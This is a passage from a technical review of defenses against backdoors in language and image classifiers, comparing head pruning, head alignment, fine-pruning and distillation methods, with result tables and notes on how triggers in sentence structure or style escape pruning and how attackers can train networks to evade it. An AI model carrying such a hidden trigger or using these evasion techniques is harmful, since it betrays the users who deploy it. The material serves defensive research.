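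The structure and style floors are high partly because the rewriting can change what a text means. In Gupta, Yan and Ren's 2022 study of another attack, *BITE*, people judged that 80% of style-rewritten SST-2 texts still deserved their original labels, but only 62% of structure-rewritten ones did. Shen and colleagues found negative reviews that rewriting had made positive, so a classifier that labels them positive is correct. A detector also flagged about a fifth of their style-rewritten test texts as foreign to SST-2. Even a perfect defense would leave many such texts with the attacker's label.

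Floors don't always carry over from one study to another, either. Shen and colleagues measured 25.46% for structure and 8.92% for rare words on a clean BERT, almost the same as Zhao and colleagues, but 79.98% for biblical style, where Zhao and colleagues measured 17.80%. Zhao and colleagues' backdoored model would have scored far below an 80% floor before any defense, so the share removed would be meaningless. The lower figure seems more plausible, because Gupta and colleagues got an attack success rate of only 17.0% after training BERT on SST-2 with 1% of the texts rewritten in biblical style, and a model with no backdoor should hardly score higher than that. The 80% may come from a different way of rewriting or counting the test texts. Whatever the reason, a control is only safe to use if it comes from the same experiment as the defense.

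### What pruning and normalisation each contribute

Zhao and colleagues also tested the two halves of PURE separately on BERT. For pruning alone, they pruned the heads and then fine-tuned normally. For normalisation alone, they fine-tuned the unpruned model with the penalty. The table shows the average LFR and standard deviation across seeds.

| Attack on BERT | Attacker's data | Pruning alone | Normalisation alone | Both (PURE) |
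|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | IMDB | 34.9% ± 35.0 | 9.7% ± 1.7 | 9.5% ± 0.9 |
| RIPPLe | IMDB | 57.5% ± 22.3 | 11.4% ± 0.4 | 11.9% ± 0.6 |
| LWP | IMDB | 21.1% ± 18.8 | 83.6% ± 5.3 | 14.6% ± 3.1 |
| LWP | Yelp | 61.8% ± 19.7 | 53.5% ± 13.7 | 16.9% ± 2.2 |
| LWP | SST-2 | 97.8% ± 2.5 | 100% ± 0 | 71.1% ± 3.3 |
| HiddenKiller | SST-2 | 35.6% ± 0.7 | 40.1% ± 1.8 | 34.5% ± 0.9 |
| StyleBkd | SST-2 | 27.4% ± 2.4 | 34.0% ± 1.8 | 29.5% ± 2.2 |

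Pruning alone is unreliable against rare-word triggers. For BadNets with IMDB, the standard deviation of the LFR across five runs is as large as the average. Because an LFR must lie between 0% and 100%, at least one of those runs must be above 60% and at least one below 20%, so pruning largely worked in some runs and largely failed in others. A user runs the procedure once and couldn't tell from clean accuracy whether it had worked.

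Normalisation alone accounts for nearly all of the reduction in LFR against BadNets and RIPPLe, with little variation between seeds. Adding pruning changed the LFR by less than a point in the two IMDB tests. Against LWP, however, normalisation alone left an LFR of 84% with IMDB, 54% with Yelp and 100% with SST-2, and it also cut clean accuracy to about 86% or 87%. Normalisation is probably less effective against LWP because its penalty works only through training. Fine-tuning barely changes BERT's first layers, so a backdoor that sits partly there would be hard for the penalty to reach, whereas pruning switches heads off directly in any layer.

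The two steps can also work better together than either does alone. With LWP planted from Yelp reviews, each step by itself left an LFR above 50%, while the combination left 16.9%. Normalisation alone would have been enough for two of the three rare-word attacks, but the user can't know which attack they face, so this result is the best argument for running both.

Against the structure and style triggers, however, pruning accounts for almost all of the small improvement. Normalisation alone lowered the LFR by less than two points, which fits the calculation that a trigger spread over many tokens barely affects the penalty. Against the style trigger, pruning worked better without the penalty than with it.

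Zhao and colleagues also varied the main settings. They tried five accuracy limits from 95% down to 55%, using pruning alone. A user who lowered the limit would see the loss of accuracy but not the fall in the LFR. They also tried penalty strengths from 0.15 to 1.35, using normalisation alone and an attacker with the user's data. They adopted 0.15 for rare words, the lowest strength in that range, so the test doesn't show whether a weaker penalty would do as well. Because each test used only half of the method, the results also don't show whether a lower accuracy limit combined with the penalty would have removed more of the LWP backdoor planted with SST-2.

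### A large clean set and heavy poisoning

All these results are for a user with a very large clean set. Zhao and colleagues gave the defender all of their SST-2 data and never tried a smaller amount. Their version has 60,570 training texts because it counts many phrases from the review sentences as separate examples. The version Gupta and colleagues used has only whole sentences, and contains 6,920 training texts.

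With a few hundred reviews, every step of PURE would be noisier, and the tests don't show which step would fail first. The clean texts also came from the same dataset as the test sentences, so the user's data always matched the data the model would be used on.

The attackers also poisoned a large share of their data: 50% of the training texts for the rare words, 30% for the structure trigger and 20% for the style trigger. Only a supplier who controls the whole training run could realistically poison that much. It isn't obvious whether PURE would remove a backdoor more easily if the poisoning were lighter. Lighter poisoning tends to plant a weaker backdoor. When Gupta and colleagues raised the share of poisoned texts from 1% to 5%, without changing any labels, the success rate of the structure attack rose from 30.9% to 49.9%. But PURE also relies on the trigger taking over heads that have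 low variance on clean text, and Zhao and colleagues looked for that pattern only in a model whose attacker had poisoned half of the negative reviews.

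## Head pruning re-tested with other rules, triggers and models

PURE removed less than half of the backdoors whose trigger was a sentence structure or a writing style. It prunes heads with low variance on clean text, which may be a poor way to choose them. If so, a better rule should remove more of these backdoors. Alternatively, the backdoors may not be confined to a few heads that a user could find and switch off. In 2025, Chapagain and colleagues tried six other rules on BERT, and the best did only slightly better than PURE. Jin and colleagues reached much lower attack success rates by retraining suspicious heads instead of pruning them, but their method needs a suspicious input as well as clean data.

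### Six rules for choosing heads

The rule that did best against the structure trigger scores each head by a gradient:

I_h^l = Σ_batches ‖∂L/∂W_{h,key}^l‖₂.

L is the classification loss on clean text, and W_{h,key}^l is the matrix that head h in layer l uses to turn token vectors into keys. A low score means that small changes to this matrix hardly affect how the model classifies clean reviews. The rule takes the norm of each batch's gradient before summing, because the gradients from different batches largely cancel in a fine-tuned model and summing them first would give every head a score near zero.

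The user prunes the lowest-scoring heads a few at a time until validation accuracy falls below 85%, then restores the more important heads from the last group. The remaining steps follow PURE, without the penalty on concentrated attention.

The gradient rule may prune heads that PURE keeps because their attention is concentrated on a separator. An attention weight a changes with its own score at the rate a(1 − a), which is close to zero when a is close to 1. Such a head therefore has a small gradient, and the gradient rule prunes it early. Chapagain and colleagues don't report which heads each rule removed, so this advantage is only plausible.

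The other five rules are:

- Layer-wise pruning uses variance scores but sets a quota for each layer, from 20% of heads in the early layers to 80% in the deepest, on the assumption that backdoors sit deep in the network.
- Gradient pruning with sparsification adds L1 and L2 penalties to the fine-tuning loss, which push weights towards zero.
- Randomised pruning removes heads at random to make several different models and combines them.
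- Reinforcement-learning pruning has an agent remove one head after another. With a small probability it picks a head at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the lowest variance.
- Bayesian pruning runs the model with random parts switched off, estimates how uncertain each head is, and removes the least uncertain.

The reinforcement-learning rule seems to involve little learning, because the variance scores are fixed in advance and only the random picks depart from them. Its results are close to PURE's own pruning step without the attention penalty: 35.54% against 35.56% on the structure trigger, and 28.11% against 27.43% on the style trigger.

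### How much a gap of two or three points means

The table gives the LFR on BERT after each defense, with standard deviations.

| Defense | LFR, structure trigger | LFR, style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 41.73% ± 3.97 | 35.37% ± 2.05 |
| Higher learning rate | 33.35% ± 3.86 | 28.22% ± 3.82 |
| Maximum-entropy fine-tuning | 49.16% ± 3.10 | 29.77% ± 5.59 |
| PURE | 34.53% ± 0.91 | 29.53% ± 2.16 |
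| Gradient | 31.71% ± 0.85 | 30.29% ± 1.36 |
| Gradient with sparsification | 33.62% ± 1.90 | 31.56% ± 2.85 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.54% ± 1.99 | 28.11% ± 1.52 |
| Layer-wise | 37.35% ± 0.78 | 33.01% ± 2.39 |
| Bayesian | 37.37% ± 1.37 | 29.52% ± 1.25 |
| Randomised | 37.54% ± 2.50 | 32.31% ± 4.34 |

In the style results, reinforcement learning beat the higher learning rate by 0.11 points, which is less than one sentence in a test set with about 430 negative sentences. The higher learning rate takes no extra work, and its results varied by nearly four points between runs.

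The gradient rule beats PURE by 2.8 points on the structure trigger. Both methods' spreads are below one point, so the choice of random seed probably doesn't explain the gap, although Chapagain and colleagues don't state how many seeds they used.

However, the two figures probably come from separate experiments. The first four rows, including clean accuracy, match Zhao and colleagues' 2024 results to the second decimal place, except for one spread. It is 3.86 here and 1.86 in the earlier paper, which looks like a copying error. Both groups work at Utah State University and may have shared their poisoned models. If they didn't, the new rules may have been tested on a slightly weaker backdoor, and the LFR after plain fine-tuning varied by four points between seeds.

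The test texts may also differ. Zhao and colleagues tested on 872 sentences and used 6,730 for validation, while Chapagain and colleagues describe the reverse, which could be a slip in the description. Clean accuracy doesn't show conclusively whether the test sets differ. However, five of the six rules scored higher than plain fine-tuning in the structure test, which is odd for methods that delete parts of a network, and slightly easier texts would explain it. With 430 negative sentences, the sampling error on an LFR near 33% is about 2.3 points, so a gap of 2.8 points between different test sets could well be chance.

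With the label flip rate (LFR) of a never-poisoned BERT as the baseline, the gradient rule removed 62% of the structure backdoor that survived plain fine-tuning, compared with 44% for PURE. There may be little left to gain, because PURE left an LFR of 30.28% even on a model that never had a backdoor, only 1.4 points below the gradient rule's result on the backdoored one. The new rules had no clean control, so it's impossible to tell how many of their remaining flips come from pruning damage.

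Later work by the same group also suggests a high floor. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) tested five models trained only on clean data, ranging from DistilBERT to language models with 7 billion parameters. The models correctly classified 74% to 79% of SST-2 texts rewritten into the trigger structure, compared with 89% to 96% of texts with an inserted rare word. The larger models did only a few points better than BERT. The paper's defense estimates the trigger from poisoned examples, so a user with only clean data can't use it.

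Even if the gradient rule's lead is real, a user would have trouble benefiting from it. The best rule against each trigger, structure or style, was worse than PURE against the other. A user who chose by clean accuracy would pick reinforcement learning, which had the highest accuracy in both tests, and would get an LFR of 35.5% on the structure trigger. Chapagain and colleagues didn't test rare-word triggers, where PURE does best, so the gradient rule might be worse there.

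### Why a trigger spread over a sentence escapes

A rare word such as "cf" sits at one position, so a head that attends to it strongly has a very uneven row of attention weights. The structure trigger has no single position, because its words are ordinary and only the order of the clauses is unusual. By the upper layers, each token's vector already carries information about the words around it, so CLS can collect a little of the signal from each of the conjunction, the comma and the verb without giving any of them much weight. The variance of the attention weights can therefore stay close to its level on clean text while the trigger is changing the label.

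This undermines both parts of PURE because there may be no hijacked heads to prune and no concentrated attention to penalise. Clean reviews also contain subordinate clauses, so the heads that detect clause order probably help with ordinary classification. Pruning them would lower validation accuracy, and the 85% limit would then stop the procedure. A different scoring rule wouldn't prevent this, which may be why the six rules differ so little.

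However, a trigger of several words doesn't always escape PURE. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, planted fixed phrases in BERT and measured how strongly each token drew the model's attention and affected its output. One word dominated in each phrase, such as "bond" in "james bond". For that phrase, the ASR was 19.8% after plain fine-tuning and 3.9% after PURE. For "the silver quill", PURE reduced the ASR to 2.5%, though plain fine-tuning had already reduced it to 4.0%. For "a crimson echo", the ASR was still 85.0% after PURE. Its main word, "crimson", stood out much less than those of the other two phrases, which could explain the difference, but three phrases are too few to establish a pattern.

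### Head alignment and its similarity score

Jin and colleagues looked for a sign of backdoor behaviour that doesn't depend on one token. They noticed that the heads of a backdoored model behave unusually alike when the input contains a trigger. They think this happens because the trigger is the simplest clue to the answer, so many heads attend mostly to it and little to the rest of the text.

They compare two heads by writing out each one's attention weights as a long list, p for one head and q for the other, and computing the cosine similarity:

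sim = p·q / (‖p‖ ‖q‖).

The similarity is 1 when the two heads' attention patterns are the same up to scale and 0 when the heads attend to entirely different tokens. Two heads that spread 90% of their attention over the same ten words in the same way have low variance but a similarity near 1, so this measure can detect a trigger that PURE's variance measure can't.

Jin and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-2-7B, a text-generating model with 7 billion parameters, after planting three backdoors. They recorded the similarity that only 1% of head pairs exceeded. It was between 0.89 and 0.93 on clean texts and between 0.97 and 0.995 on triggered texts. For the structure trigger, it rose from 0.885 to 0.972.

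Some heads are alike for harmless reasons, so the method also considers how much each head matters to the answer. The safety score of a head is

S = 1 − [α × (highest similarity to another head) + (1 − α) × G/G_max].

G is the head's importance, the average size of the product of its output and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. G_max is the largest importance of any head, and Jin and colleagues set α to 0.7. A head is suspicious if S is below 0.3 and safe if S is above 0.7. For example, a head with a similarity of 0.99 and a fifth of the maximum importance is suspicious because its S is 1 − (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 0.25. Even a head with zero importance is safe only if its similarity to every other head in the comparison is below 0.43.

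Here, high importance is a reason to prune a head, whereas Chapagain and colleagues' gradient rule prunes heads with low importance. The two rules are compatible because they measure importance on different texts. The heads that are important on a clean review do the classification, while those that are important on a triggered review are likely to be carrying the backdoor.

The user then freezes the safe heads and trains the suspicious ones to imitate their average attention pattern, Ā_safe, on the suspicious text x. The training minimises

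L_align = Σ_{suspicious h} ‖A^h(x) − Ā_safe(x)‖²,

which is the sum of squared differences between the attention weights. Afterwards the user fine-tunes on a small number of clean examples, with a learning rate forty times lower for suspicious heads than for safe ones, so as not to revive the backdoor.

The text x arrives while the model is in use. The user monitors the similarity between heads on each incoming text and starts the repair when that similarity is unusually high. A user who checked a new model only with private reviews would have no triggered text to align on. PURE assumes less, because its user can treat the model before anyone sends it a triggered text.

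### PURE on BERT and Llama-2

Jin and colleagues tested head alignment against fine-pruning, maximum-entropy fine-tuning and PURE. They used SST-2 for sentiment and AG's News, which contains news items in four topics. Their five attacks used a rare word, the HiddenKiller sentence structure, an exclamatory sentence, synonym replacement, and text rewritten by ChatGPT. Each attack poisoned 20% of the training examples. The table gives the ASR averaged over the five attacks.

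| Model and task | No defense | Fine-pruning | Maximum entropy | PURE | Head alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 94.2% | 32.9% | 26.4% | 26.0% | 16.9% |
| BERT, news topics | 95.7% | 26.7% | 15.7% | 25.2% | 15.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 86.2% | 43.2% | 25.0% | 35.4% | 22.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, news topics | 79.6% | 46.8% | 25.8% | 41.5% | 25.9% |

For BERT on sentiment, PURE reduced the attack success rate from between 90% and nearly 100% to between 17.0% for the rare-word trigger and 35.3% for the structure trigger. For Llama-2, it reduced the rate from 76–89% to 28.4–46.9% over the two tasks.

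The undefended rates are much higher here than in the PURE paper, with the structure trigger working on 94.2% of texts instead of 41.7%. The main reason is probably that Zhao and colleagues measured the attack after the user's clean fine-tuning, while Jin and colleagues seem to have measured it straight after poisoning. PURE therefore appears to remove 59 points in Jin and colleagues' study and 7 in the PURE paper, although it leaves almost the same rate in both. Jin and colleagues report no floor. They also report no baseline with plain fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the 59 points is due to pruning and the penalty.

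The Llama-2 results are weak evidence about head pruning. PURE uses attention from the CLS token, which Llama-2 doesn't have. Llama-2 predicts the next word from the last position, so attention from there would be a natural substitute, but Jin and colleagues don't say what they used. They also kept the 85% accuracy limit, although the undefended model was already below 85% on clean texts in eight of the ten Llama-2 tests. In those eight, PURE would have stopped after pruning one of the model's 1,024 heads unless the first fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy. The models were also poor classifiers for their size, with 82% to 87% accuracy on SST-2. Chapagain and colleagues' 2026 tests included Llama-2 models that scored 94% or more after treatment.

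Maximum-entropy fine-tuning needs only clean data, and on Llama-2 it came within 1.4 points of head alignment on average. On sentiment tasks with BERT, head alignment was clearly better. The suspicious input that head alignment also uses therefore helped in some settings and made little difference in others.

Jin and colleagues also ran the fine-tuning step without the alignment, which left an ASR of 38% to 68% on the classification tasks. They repeated this on text generation, with backdoors that made Llama-2 and Mistral-7B slant their answers or refuse to respond when a phrase such as "Current year: 2024" appeared. Without a defense, the ASR was 86% to 99%. Fine-tuning alone left 31% to 69%, while the full method left 9% to 26%. Alignment alone left 11% to 30%, but performance on clean prompts fell by 6 to 13 points. The fine-tuning result isn't a fair test of what clean data can do, because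 the low learning rate on suspicious heads would preserve any backdoor they still contained. Jin and colleagues didn't run PURE on the generation tasks.

### Uneven results with rare words

Even with rare words, PURE's results depend heavily on the model and the dataset. Das and colleagues tested PURE on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller model that reuses one layer's parameters throughout), with attacks that used rare words or learned word substitutions. The ASR after PURE ranged from 1.3% to 99.2%. For DistilBERT with the RIPPLe attack on SST-2, it was 98.5%, against 12.4% in Zhao and colleagues' test. Das and colleagues trained this attack for ten passes over the data instead of five, which may have planted a more durable backdoor, but they don't investigate why the results differ.

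The lowest ASR (1.3%, ALBERT) and the highest (99.2%, RoBERTa) both come from BadNets attacks on news classification. After PURE, clean accuracy was 94.1% for ALBERT and 94.8% for RoBERTa, so the model that still had a working backdoor looked slightly better to the user.

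## Fine-pruning when the clean set is small

The PURE tests don't show how well a pruning defense works for a user with only a few hundred clean texts. The evidence is better for fine-pruning, the 2018 method that inspired PURE. In October 2026 Xu and colleagues ran it on image classifiers with clean sets of 500 to 50,000 images. With 500 images, it still removed the backdoor from nine out of ten models but lowered clean accuracy by almost four points. That result covers only one kind of trigger and one way of pruning.

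### Removing the neurons that stay idle

Liu and colleagues started from an earlier finding that some neurons in backdoored image models output almost nothing on ordinary images but become active when the trigger appears. They reasoned that a network must have spare capacity if it can learn a hidden behaviour without getting worse at its main task, and that the backdoor occupies this capacity. If so, the user can find the neurons that carry the backdoor without knowing the trigger, by looking for those that stay inactive on clean data.

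The method has four steps:

1. Run the clean validation inputs through the network and record each neuron's average output.
2. Remove neurons one after another, starting with the lowest average, and measure validation accuracy after each removal.
3. Stop when accuracy falls below a limit chosen in advance.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, because changes there affect an image network's behaviour most. The pruning had roughly three phases. It first removed neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which had no effect. It then removed neurons that only the trigger activates, and attack success dropped sharply while clean accuracy held. Finally, it removed neurons that clean inputs need, and accuracy fell.

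The attacks failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned. A user can't tell when this happens, so they keep pruning until accuracy drops. When Liu and colleagues stopped at an accuracy loss of about four points, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% on face recognition, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. Fine-tuning alone did much worse on speech and traffic signs.

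An attacker who expects pruning can train the network so that the same neurons handle both clean and triggered inputs. Liu and colleagues built this attack, and it evaded pruning. However, fine-tuning on clean data can change neurons that are active on clean inputs, including the shared ones that pruning has to keep. Pruning is still useful because it removes inactive neurons, which fine-tuning can't change. In the best cases, combining the two steps reduced attack success to 0% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

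The assumption about idle neurons can fail in language models. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, pruned the least active 30% of neurons in a backdoored model. Clean accuracy fell from 98.35% to 89.45%, and most of the triggers worked as well as before. They don't describe any fine-tuning after the pruning, so they tested only the pruning step of the method.

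### What the defense costs a model without a backdoor

Papers usually measure the harm a defense does by how much accuracy the poisoned model loses. Users don't know whether their model has a backdoor, so they also need to know how much accuracy a clean model would lose. To measure this, Xu and colleagues train a second model, the twin, with the same recipe, random seed and data order, but with the original example in place of each poisoned one. They apply the same defense to both models. The twin has no backdoor to remove, so any accuracy it loses is due to the defense itself. They call this loss the tare, after the weight of the empty container that a scale subtracts.

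One of their results shows why the subtraction matters. On BackdoorBench, a public benchmark of backdoor attacks and defenses, they poisoned a tenth of the training images with a small patch and applied fine-pruning to eleven pairs of models. The average accuracies work out as follows:

| Model | Before fine-pruning | After fine-pruning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 91.65% | 91.87% | −0.22 points |
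| Never-poisoned twin | 93.71% | 92.66% | 1.05 points |

Fine-pruning lowers accuracy by 1.05 points when the downloaded model is clean. The first row shows no loss because poisoning had already lowered that model's accuracy by 2.06 points, and fine-tuning on clean data recovered a little of it.

If a downloaded model has a backdoor with probability p, the expected loss is

(1 − p) × 1.05 + p × (−0.22).

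For p = 0.1 that comes to 0.92 points, much closer to the twin's loss than to the published one. The benchmark also exaggerates such gains because the learning rate never decreases during training for three of its sixteen attacks. This leaves the models undertrained, so fine-tuning improves even their never-poisoned twins.

A downstream user can't build the twin, because that requires the attacker's training data. A clean model trained independently with the same recipe is a good substitute for the twin in fine-pruning, but downstream users rarely have one. The twin is a tool for researchers, whose results can give users a rough idea of what to expect.

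### From 500 clean images to 50,000

For the clean-data experiment, Xu and colleagues planted a patch trigger in ten classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photos in ten classes. Their fine-pruning switched off the least active 30% of channels in every layer, then fine-tuned for ten passes over the clean set. (Channels are the units removed when pruning a convolutional network, and correspond to the "neurons" in the 2018 method.) They compared this with ten passes of plain fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.02. As elsewhere in their work, they count a backdoor as removed when the trigger works at most 5% of the time.

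| Clean images | Fine-pruning: points lost by the twin | Fine-pruning: backdoors removed | Fine-tuning: points lost by the twin | Fine-tuning: backdoors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 3.79 | 9 of 10 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 1,000 (2%) | 3.19 | 10 of 10 | 0.57 | 1 of 10 |
| 1,250 (2.5%) | 2.88 | 10 of 10 | 0.67 | 1 of 10 |
| 2,500 (5%) | 2.17 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 5,000 (10%) | 1.72 | 9 of 9 | 1.06 | 1 of 10 |
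| 10,000 (20%) | 1.21 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 50,000 (100%) | 0.28 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

With a small clean set, fine-pruning removes the backdoor almost as well but leaves the model less accurate. Five hundred images, about 50 per class, were enough to find the idle channels but not to repair the damage from removing them. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 classifier that had no backdoor. After fine-tuning on 1% of the data, its accuracy was 2.8 points below the original when they had pruned 20% of the network and 27.8 points below when they had pruned 60%. After fine-tuning on all the data, the losses were 0.3 and 1.1 points.

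Plain fine-tuning shows the opposite pattern. It lowers clean accuracy only slightly at any clean-set size, but it removed almost no backdoors until the user had 10,000 images. The smallest drop in accuracy among the six partial clean sets was 0.28 points, and the trigger still worked in all ten models, so a user who compared the two defenses by clean accuracy would choose the one that had failed.

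The amount of data and the amount of training vary together in the table, so their effects can't be separated. Ten passes over 50,000 images take 100 times as many training steps as ten passes over 500, and Xu and colleagues attribute the differences in results mainly to the number of steps. Fine-tuning on 500 images for much longer might work better.

Xu and colleagues did hold the number of steps constant in a small experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it for 250 steps on clean sets of 250 to 4,000 examples, and the backdoor disappeared at all five sizes. The twin lost between 7.5 and 14.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, with no trend by size. This fits the idea that the amount of training matters more than the number of examples. But the experiment used only one pair of models, and two of the training runs were unstable, so they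 don't base any conclusion on it.

The user also cannot tell from the accuracy loss whether the model had a backdoor. With 500 images, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.80 points in the poisoned models and 3.79 points in their twins. Across all seven sizes and both defenses, the two losses never differed by more than 0.4 points.

### The same defense on differently trained models

How well a defense removes a backdoor depends heavily on how the attacker trained the model. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two groups of classifiers poisoned with the same type of trigger, a 3×3-pixel patch. They used 5% of the clean data, a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 passes for both groups. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all eleven models from BackdoorBench but from only one of the eight that the researchers had trained themselves. Attack success afterwards averaged 1.5% for the BackdoorBench models and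 36.9% for the researchers' own.

The obvious difference was the training recipe. BackdoorBench trains its poisoned models for 100 passes at a learning rate of 0.01, and Xu and colleagues trained theirs for 40 passes at 0.1. When they rebuilt their models with the full BackdoorBench recipe, fine-tuning worked again. When they changed only the learning rate, fine-tuning removed the backdoor from one model in three. They don't name a cause, because the recipes also produced backdoors of slightly different strength.

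Fine-pruning was just as sensitive when they pruned only the last convolutional layer, as Liu and colleagues had. This version failed in all 88 tests on their own models, which removed between 10% and 95% of the layer, but it worked on the models rebuilt with the BackdoorBench recipe. Pruning every layer worked on both sets of models. The high removal rates in the table therefore come from a more thorough version of the method than the original.

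Results also depend on the trigger. In BackdoorBench, Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a related distillation method against four attacks whose triggers cover the whole picture, for example by blending a faint second image into it. The three defenses removed the backdoor in one of 69 tests. PURE has similar trouble when the trigger is a sentence structure, which also has no single location, though the networks and pruning rules are quite different.

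The user doesn't know which training recipe or trigger the attacker chose, so a removal rate published for a given size of clean set may not apply to the model they downloaded.

### How a small validation set blurs the stopping rule

Xu and colleagues pruned a fixed 30% of channels in the clean-data experiment, so they did not have to decide when to stop. PURE and the six head-pruning rules of Chapagain and colleagues use validation accuracy to decide when to stop, and validation accuracy is unreliable when the clean set is small.

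If a model's true accuracy is a and the user measures it on n texts, the standard error of the measurement is

SE = √(a(1 − a)/n).

At PURE's limit of 85%, a(1 − a) is 0.1275. The table gives the standard error for four validation set sizes, and the range within two standard errors of the limit.

| Validation texts | Standard error | Range of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 6,730 (Zhao and colleagues' validation set) | 0.4 points | 84.1% to 85.9% |
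| 872 (their SST-2 test set) | 1.2 points | 82.6% to 87.4% |
| 100 | 3.6 points | 77.9% to 92.1% |
| 30 | 6.5 points | 72.0% to 98.0% |

The last row is plausible. Zhao and colleagues held out one text in ten for validation, and a user with 300 reviews who did the same would have 30. A standard error of 6.5 points is nearly as large as the drop in accuracy that PURE's limit allows for BERT.

Suppose pruning has brought the model to a true accuracy of 88%, three points above the limit. With 100 validation texts, there is about a one in seven chance that the measured accuracy is already below 85% and the user stops too early. With 872 texts, the chance is about one in 300. PURE also measures every pruned version on the same texts, so measuring again after pruning the next head doesn't average the error away. If the 100 texts are unusually hard, every measured accuracy is too low, and the user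 keeps heads that should have been pruned. If they are unusually easy, the user prunes too far and doesn't notice the damage. The user would need about 1,275 validation texts to bring the standard error down to one point.

A limit on the drop in accuracy, like the four points that Liu and colleagues used, is somewhat less noisy than a fixed 85% threshold, because the same hard texts lower accuracy both before and after pruning. If, on a hundred texts, pruning turns five correct answers into wrong ones and corrects one error, the measured drop is four points with a standard error of about 2.4. That is smaller than 3.6, but still more than half of the drop.

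Pruning may stop too soon even when the defender measures the model's accuracy correctly. Xu and colleagues tested adversarial neuron pruning, a 2021 method that removes the neurons most sensitive to small disturbances of their parameters. They pruned as many neurons as they could without lowering accuracy on the defender's own data by more than two points. This removed the backdoor from three of fourteen models and left an average attack success rate of 51%. When they instead pruned a fixed 20% of the neurons, the method removed the backdoor from five of eight models, but it lowered accuracy by 7.7 points and destroyed two of the eight.

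Fixing the amount of pruning in advance would avoid the noisy measurement, but the user would have to guess the right amount. When Xu and colleagues tested different amounts using 5% of the clean data, removing 10% of the channels eliminated the backdoor in three of eight models, and removing 20%, 30% or 40% eliminated it in all eight. The average accuracy loss was 1.1 points at 20% and 3.4 at 40%. Users who wanted to protect accuracy would tend to choose 10%, which was too little for most of the models.

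### Object detectors with as few as 25 images

Other defenses work better with small clean sets. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) presents one for object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a picture and name them. A trigger on an object made the detector misname or miss it. For each clean image, the method computes a slight change to one object that causes the same kind of mistake, as a substitute for the unknown trigger, and then trains the detector to detect and name that object correctly anyway.

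The defender had 5%, 2.5% or 1.25% of the clean data. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, median attack success after the strongest version of the method was 16.3% with roughly 500 clean images, 23.9% with 250 and 26.9% with 125. On a set of traffic-sign images, it was 3.7% with about 100 images, 15.1% with 50 and 10.8% with 25. The traffic-sign results don't rise steadily as the clean set shrinks, which suggests that chance plays a large part at these sizes. A simpler version of the method was less robust, and its median attack success on traffic signs rose from 5.9% with 100 images to 43.3% with 25.

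Fine-pruning did badly even with the largest of these clean sets. After pruning and fine-tuning, median attack success was 94.7% on Pascal VOC and 74.7% on traffic signs, while the detectors kept at least 97% of their clean detection score. When Dunnett and colleagues pruned larger shares of the network without fine-tuning, attack success on the misnaming backdoors fell below 50% only once the detector itself was failing.

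### MBTSAD and a fifth of the clean texts

*MBTSAD* (Ding, Niu and Yi, 2025) defends language models when the user has a small part of the clean data and no trusted copy of the model. The user makes three altered copies of every clean text by splitting words at random places, so that "funny" becomes "fu nny", and retrains the backdoored model on these copies with their correct labels. The user then trains the original backdoored model to imitate the retrained model's attention patterns and internal vectors while still classifying correctly. Ding and colleagues think the split words help because they differ from the attacker's training data, so the model has to rely on more general features.

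They tested it on BERT with 20% of the clean training data, against three rare-word attacks that poisoned 10% of the training examples. Two of these, BadNets and layerwise weight poisoning (LWP), were also in the PURE tests. The third, embedding poisoning, changes only the vector of one trigger word. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Attack | Data | No defense | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | MBTSAD |
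|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | SST-2 | 89.9% | 65.0% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| BadNets | IMDb | 89.9% | 85.8% | 52.1% | 17.2% |
| LWP | SST-2 | 94.4% | 93.4% | 18.5% | 15.9% |
| LWP | IMDb | 95.5% | 95.5% | 27.1% | 16.3% |
| Embedding poisoning | SST-2 | 95.2% | 93.8% | 78.4% | 12.8% |
| Embedding poisoning | IMDb | 98.7% | 84.0% | 38.0% | 9.6% |

Fine-pruning did much better here than in the 2021 language-model test, possibly because the user fine-tuned after pruning. It did worst against embedding poisoning on SST-2, which makes sense because the method assumes that the attacker's training has put idle neurons to use. Embedding poisoning leaves every neuron in BERT unchanged, so there may be no such neurons to prune.

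Fine-pruning also lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 by 2.0 to 3.6 points, while MBTSAD lowered it by at most 2.1. Ding and colleagues attribute fine-pruning's loss to the limited clean data. They tested only one clean-set size, so their own results can't confirm this, but the image experiments of Xu and colleagues make it plausible.

MBTSAD's results are weaker evidence about very small clean sets than its purpose suggests, because a fifth of the IMDb training set is still 5,000 reviews. Ding and colleagues also chose the weights in the teacher-and-student loss separately for each attack, which a user who doesn't know the attack can't do.

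All these experiments with limited clean data pruned neurons or channels rather than attention heads, so the results may not apply to PURE. A standard BERT has 144 heads and more than 36,000 neurons in its feed-forward layers. Each head is therefore a much larger part of the network than a neuron, and stopping one or two heads too early or too late is a larger mistake. PURE's second fine-tuning also has to repair the pruned model on the same few texts, and in the image experiments a lack of data harmed the repair step most.

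## Fine-tuning against backdoors planted with few poisoned examples

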